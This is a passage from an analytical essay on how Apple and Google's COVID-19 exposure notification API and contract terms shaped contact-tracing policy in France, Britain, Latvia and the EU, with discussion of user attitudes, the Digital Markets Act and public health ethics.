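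Michelle Kendall, who joined the first study of the NHS app late, wrote that the privacy-preserving design left her co-authors "very little data to work with" (*Impact of NHS COVID-19 app*, 2021). Data could also be limited under a centralised design. The French government had to issue a decree in February 2021 before it could analyse usage in detail, and it could keep those statistics for only three months.

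Culler and colleagues thought the system could give health authorities more information and still meet the companies' privacy goals. They proposed "lighthouses", phones or cheap beacons in shops and buses that would broadcast changing identifiers as a person's phone does. If a patient told a tracer that they had visited a certain shop, the shop could publish its keys to warn app users who had been there. The patient would not need the app, so coverage of those visits would grow in proportion to *p* instead of *p*². The shop could also check its own exposure and tell the health authority where the virus was spreading.

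The second part of the proposal was a shared store of patients' keys, so that several local apps could work together. Culler and colleagues admitted that anyone who pooled identifiers from many lighthouses could work out where infected people had been, and suggested transmit-only beacons as one remedy. They did not report a trial. The NHS app did something similar by letting users scan a code at the door of a venue, but by 20 January 2021 it had issued alerts for only 226 events.

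Kendall and colleagues report in their methods section that Google, Apple and Britain's data protection regulator approved the NHS app's design, including what data it collected. The companies therefore had a say in what a health service could learn about its own programme. Studies of effectiveness can show whether the app helped, but not whether the companies were entitled to that say, which doesn't depend on how many lives the app saved.

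### What users thought

Sharon helped to write a study of public attitudes, Lucivero, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Normative positions towards COVID-19 contact-tracing apps*. The team interviewed 349 people in nine European countries in April and early May 2020, when most of the apps were still plans. They found five positions:

- opposition, usually from fear of surveillance
- doubt that an app would work
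- careful weighing of benefits against privacy, which mostly ended in favour of the app
- resignation, on the grounds that companies track everyone already
- support

A single interviewee could express several of these views. The team recruited people through email lists, social media and personal contacts, so the study shows the range of opinion but not how common each view was.

Many interviewees talked about trading privacy for public health, as one would expect from Sharon's account of the public debate. But much of the opposition was to the state. Some people who tolerated tracking by companies objected to a government app because it felt imposed. Lucivero and colleagues also report a widespread view that governments could not control what companies did with data, which is closer to Sharon's own concern.

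In *Digital Contact Tracing*, an undergraduate honours paper, Draper (2025) tested whether it matters who releases an app. In June 2022 Draper surveyed 101 American adults, telling about half that an app came from Google and Apple and the rest that it came from the federal government. Some in each group also read an explanation of how the app protected privacy. Eighteen of the 51 people in the company group said they would trust the app, as did 16 of the 50 in the government group. The explanation made no significant difference overall either, though many who read it did not fully understand it. With groups this small, the survey could easily have missed a real difference of ten or fifteen percentage points, and Draper calls the results inconclusive.

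## What governments' dealings with Apple and Google show about control of policy

Before a health authority could use the API, it had to accept a contract. Apple attached an addendum to its usual developer licence, as Apple (2020) explained in a letter to American attorneys general. Google had separate terms, and the version that Google (2020) issued on 4 May runs to only a few pages. It still settled much of how a country could run digital contact tracing:

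- A government health authority had to publish or endorse the app. Each country could have one app, unless it took a regional approach or Google agreed otherwise.
- Users had to consent before using the app, and the app could not demand personal data in return for warnings.
- The authority could use the app only to respond to COVID-19, never for law enforcement or to police quarantine.
- The app could not request the phone's location, and it needed Google's approval to request other permissions, such as access to contacts or storage.
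- The authority could keep patients' keys for no more than 30 days and could not use the system to link particular people together.

Apple and Google told reporters that limiting each country to one app would reduce fragmentation and increase adoption, according to VentureBeat. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Apple & Google Update Terms for COVID-19 Apps* explains that the companies restricted the API to health departments because it gave apps wider access to Bluetooth scanning. Many legislatures would have written similar rules, but here the suppliers wrote them and checked that their government customers obeyed. A Google witness told Canadian MPs on 21 May 2020, "We need to make sure that they respect our terms and conditions," in testimony reproduced by openparliament.ca (2020).

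Google's terms make the app's publisher "solely responsible" for obeying data protection law and state that Google has "no role in determining the purposes for which, or manner in which," the app processes personal data. That may be correct under data protection law, since Google received no contact data. The description is still odd, because Google had just banned location data and set a 30-day limit on keeping keys.

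### How a specification acts as policy

Some of the API's limits were in its code, so a health ministry could not get them changed the way a law can be. A later parliament can repeal a ban on location tracking, and a court can decide what counts as "location". But the operating system kept the identifiers it had collected away from the app, so a ministry that wanted a map of contacts could not get one by changing the law on its own app.

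Other limits were set only by policy. Tracing apps could technically have requested a phone's location, but Apple and Google banned this, and they could have waived the ban for a government with a good case. They also had to interpret their rules as new uses came up. When some countries wanted to put vaccination and test certificates in their tracing apps, Google recommended against it and set minimum requirements for those that went ahead. France did not have to follow that advice because its app did not use the API.

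### France

The French government was already working on a centralised app when Apple and Google announced their system. In April 2020 its digital minister, Cédric O, publicly asked Apple to lift its restriction on apps using Bluetooth in the background. Sharon, citing Politico, writes that the companies told French officials they would work only with decentralised technologies.

France launched its app without the Apple/Google system. Lanzing, Lievevrouw and Siffels (2022), in *It Takes Two to Techno-Tango*, note that France chose its app through public debate and a vote, which gave the design a stronger democratic basis than most. But the app had to work within Apple's ordinary Bluetooth limits, and the press portrayed the government as caring less about privacy than Apple and Google did. The limits on iPhones probably hurt the app's first version, although nobody has shown how much of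 its low uptake they explain.

### Britain

Britain also started with a centralised app, which NHSX, the health service's technology unit, had been building since early March 2020. The fullest account is a case study by Chatham House, a London policy institute. According to the study, NHSX consulted the national cyber security agency and the data protection regulator on the design, and chose a centralised system for epidemiological reasons, such as spotting local outbreaks.

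After a trial version launched, reports emerged that the app failed to detect iPhones with locked screens. Apple would not change this for an app outside its own system. On 18 June the government announced that it would switch to the API. It had spent about £11.8 million on the first app by then. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, called Apple "intransigent". The replacement launched on 24 September, so England and Wales went through the summer without a national app.

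A second dispute followed in April 2021, when the NHS app was well established. The app already alerted users who had scanned a code at a venue if local authorities later flagged the venue. According to *Apple and Google flex privacy muscles* (Meyer, 2021), an update would have encouraged infected users to upload the list of places they had visited, so that alerts could go out without waiting for local officials. The companies blocked the update. The health department said only that the feature "has been delayed" and that discussions were continuing.

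9to5Google quotes the clause, which barred apps from sharing "location data from the user's device" with the health authority. Whether the update broke this rule is arguable. Sharing would have been optional, and users had recorded each visit themselves by scanning a code. But a list of the pubs someone has been to shows where they were more precisely than many GPS readings. The important point for Sharon's argument is that Apple and Google, which wrote the rule, also decided whether the update broke it.

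Apple and Google's veto, however, applied only to combining contact tracing and the sharing of visits in one app. A government could still adopt the policy if it was willing to ask people to install a second app. Scotland had let people share their visits since December 2020 through a check-in app separate from its tracing app, and the British government could have done the same in England.

### Latvia

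Latvia was one of the early adopters of the API, but Ieva Ilves, an adviser to its president, complained about the companies in a *Guardian* article of June 2020 that Sharon quotes. Ilves described talks with them as running "into a Silicon Valley-built brick wall" and questioned whether Google or Apple should tell an elected government or its health institutions what they could put in an app. Sharon adds that officials in Britain and North Dakota had similar frustrations.

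This is one official's account of a negotiation, in an opinion piece, and Latvia accepted the terms. But it shows that resentment was not limited to governments that wanted a central database, since a country could agree with the companies about the design and still object to having no say over the conditions.

### Who ended it

Hoepman worried in 2020 that nobody outside the companies could ensure that the system would ever be switched off. In practice, health authorities closed their own services and so controlled when national tracing stopped, which was a real part of policy. Switzerland deactivated SwissCovid on 1 April 2022, and the NHS app closed on 27 April 2023. But governments had no comparable control over what stayed in the operating system afterwards.

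### Imposed, or worked out between them?

Chatham House blames the failure of the first British app on "the imposition of a policy decision on a democratically elected government". It argues that Apple and Google favoured individual rights over collective health by withholding essential technology until Britain accepted their preferred way of storing data. People familiar with the app's development told Chatham House researchers that the companies had lobbied decision-makers in several countries to drop home-grown apps.

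The study goes too far in concluding that governments "had no choice but to comply", since France did not. It also lists Singapore among the countries that switched to the API, but Singapore kept its own system. The public health professionals interviewed for the study all considered centralised data essential for epidemiology. That may be true for tracking outbreaks, but the second NHS app probably prevented a substantial number of infections without centralised data.

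The study also contains evidence that the British government did much damage to public health expertise independently of Apple and Google. After a decade of cuts to local public health teams, it hired contact tracers centrally through the contractors Sitel and Serco. One recruit with a doctorate in public health finished his training in April 2020 and had received no assignments by September. In England, outsourcing seems to have done more than the API to crowd out public health experts.

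Lanzing and colleagues describe a "techno-tango" in which the EU and the companies shaped each other's decisions and each sometimes took the lead. They reject the view that governments were mere victims. The European Commission had called for a common, privacy-respecting approach to apps on 8 April 2020, two days before the companies' announcement. On 17 April it issued guidance that favoured decentralised storage and advised against using location data. Two days later, some 300 scientists published a joint statement applauding the companies' plan. On this account, most EU countries adopted the API partly because European institutions and researchers had told them it was the most privacy-friendly option.

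The disagreement is friendly. Siffels works at Sharon's university, and the article thanks Sharon for her comments. The article presents its proposal as tentative, and the dates support only part of it. The companies had announced a decentralised design before the guidance and the scientists' statement came out, so neither can explain that choice. Europe's influence at that stage must have come through its existing data protection law or through the DP-3T researchers.

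The case for mutual influence is stronger for the contract. In mid-April EU governments agreed that apps had to be voluntary, temporary and approved by a national authority, and had to protect personal data. Google's terms of 4 May also required consent, an authority's endorsement and strict limits on data. These requirements are fairly obvious, so the overlap could be a coincidence, but the companies were at least not forcing values on Europe that it didn't share.

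Lanzing and colleagues also ask why EU governments judged the API mainly by whether it complied with data protection law, and gave so little weight to digital sovereignty, meaning democratic control over digital systems. The question supports Sharon's argument, because if public bodies treated privacy as the main test, a company that passed it had little else to justify.

### Where the refusal changed the outcome

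The companies' refusal to support centralised apps made little difference in Switzerland, where DP-3T's leading researchers worked and the government wanted a decentralised app anyway. Its effect in Germany is harder to judge. The German government gave up its centralised plan on 26 April 2020, after Apple had refused to help, but also after CISPA had left the PEPP-PT consortium and the scientists had published their statement. Pressure from either Apple or the researchers might have been enough to change the plan.

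In Britain the refusal was almost certainly decisive. The government had heard the same privacy arguments as Germany but carried on for nearly two more months, giving way once its own app had failed on iPhones. An article from SCL, the Society for Computers and Law, reaches the same conclusion from the opposite political direction, arguing that the government would almost certainly have released the first app if it had been compatible, "privacy be damned".

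France kept its design but had to run it under worse conditions. In April 2021, long after any argument about centralised databases was over, the companies alone stopped the NHS update. Norway suspended its first app in June 2020 after the national data protection authority objected to it, so Kraaijeveld and Sharon's later paper, discussed below, is misleading when it names Norway as another country that had to redesign its app to suit the companies.

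So "imposed" fits Britain, especially in the 2021 dispute, but not Europe as a whole. Even in Britain, the companies had not taken anything away, since iPhones restricted Bluetooth for all apps before the pandemic. But Apple then lifted the restriction only for health authorities whose apps used one design, and that limit was a decision about health policy.

### Did the companies protect citizens from their governments?

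Many privacy campaigners thought the companies had made the right decision, regardless of who was entitled to make it. SCL's article argues that the companies' dominance "worked for the benefit of UK citizens" and gave the world a single standard that worked on most phones. There were good reasons to distrust the British government. According to Chatham House, leaked advice suggested that ministers could become able to identify people in the supposedly anonymous data, and the government admitted deploying the app without the impact assessment that data protection law required.

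Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, a British campaign group, made the argument more cautiously after the 2021 dispute. Meyer reports him saying that the companies' power "should make us concerned", but so should the government's habit of grabbing surveillance powers and neglecting oversight.

Companies may protect people least where governments are most dangerous. SCL's article says Apple and Google had both given in to Russian pressure and shown Crimea as part of Russia on their maps. It describes them as "rule-takers" with authoritarian regimes and "rule-givers" with democratic ones, since a democracy would find it much harder to ban them outright. A company that refuses a government's demands for commercial reasons can also give in when those reasons change.

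Killock's argument is strong if the only choice is between an unchecked ministry and an unchecked company, but Norway had an alternative in its data protection authority. Like Apple, the authority is unelected and obstructed an elected government's app during the pandemic. However, it acted under a law that parliament had passed and could amend, and it had to give legal reasons for its decision. British ministers had no equivalent way to contest Apple's refusal.

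Michael Veale, a legal scholar at University College London who helped to design DP-3T, argued in the *Guardian* in July 2020 that the problem with Apple and Google's toolkit was control of the infrastructure, not privacy. A company that decides what software billions of phones can run has power over their owners even if it never collects their data. Veale had wanted the decentralised design, which the companies chose, so his criticism is hard to dismiss as the complaint of a disappointed government. It also supports the view that Apple and Google's power came more from owning the operating systems than from expertise.

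### Preconditions for entering a sphere

Sharon's 2020 paper ends by recommending "pre-conditions for sphere penetration, in law, professional practice and oversight", which would protect existing expertise while allowing useful combinations of skills. It does not specify these conditions. For contact tracing, an obvious one would have been giving health authorities the right to appeal to an independent body when Apple or Google refused a request.

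Sharon and the legal scholar Raphaël Gellert have argued that EU digital regulation fails to deal properly with three risks, which IViR's *Regulating Big Tech expansionism?* (2023) summarises. The risks are dependence on Big Tech companies, the reshaping of health or education to suit them, and an unfair return for the public sector from its partnerships with them. Sharon had already raised the first two in 2020.

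Sharon and Gellert trace the gap to what EU law was designed to protect. The law focuses on personal data, which are not always at stake, and on civil and political rights, when social and economic rights may be in more danger. It is also meant to make markets fairer, although health and education are not markets that need more competition.

The Digital Markets Act, an EU law that imposes special duties on the largest platforms, is relevant to the Bluetooth dispute. It requires Apple to give other providers access to the same iPhone features as its own products and services. In March 2025 the European Commission specified what Apple must do for nine connectivity features, including apps' ability to keep working in the background. Apple challenged the decision in court.

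The decision would probably not have helped the French app. The decision was written for makers of connected devices, such as watches and headphones, whose apps communicate with a product the user has chosen to pair. A tracing app has to exchange signals with strangers' phones all day. A health authority could try to claim the same access under the law's general duty, but Apple could reply that the restriction was necessary for the phone's security. Apple would still have to defend its refusal to a public regulator, which it never had to do in 2020. The law does not apply in Britain, where the refusal mattered most.

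### The public health argument

Kraaijeveld and Sharon (2025), in *The Increasing Influence of Big Tech in Health and Medicine*, apply public health ethics to technology companies. Medical ethics is mainly about a patient's consent and safety, while public health ethics covers effects on whole populations and when a government may restrict people's freedom to protect them. Kraaijeveld and Sharon start from John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that preventing harm to others can justify limiting someone's freedom. They argue that an unacceptable risk to public health gives governments a reason to intervene in what technology companies do, though not a conclusive one, because governments must also consider the benefits.

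This gives Sharon a way to weigh a transgression's benefits against its dangers, which her argument from Walzer lacked, but it also makes contact tracing a weaker example. Kraaijeveld and Sharon grant that the companies' involvement was good for privacy and call its benefits for public health questionable. The NHS app appears to have done good compared with having no app. To show harm, Kraaijeveld and Sharon would need to compare it with a centralised app that had full use of Bluetooth on iPhones, but none existed because Apple did not permit one.

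They object to the process regardless of that comparison. They write that the outcome did not come from informed public deliberation, since the companies dictated the terms, and that "simple acquiescence" by governments is not ethically desirable.

The paper is more specific than Sharon's earlier work about what governments could demand. One of its examples is "paying twice", where a health service lets a company train AI models on publicly funded data and then has to buy the resulting product. Early in the pandemic, the NHS gave Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir access to data in exchange for analytics, and the original agreements gave the companies property rights in the models. Governments could charge for access to such data or require a lower price for the product. Those remedies work because the companies want the health service's data. With the API, governments needed help from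 Apple and Google, which asked for no money or patient data and could decline.
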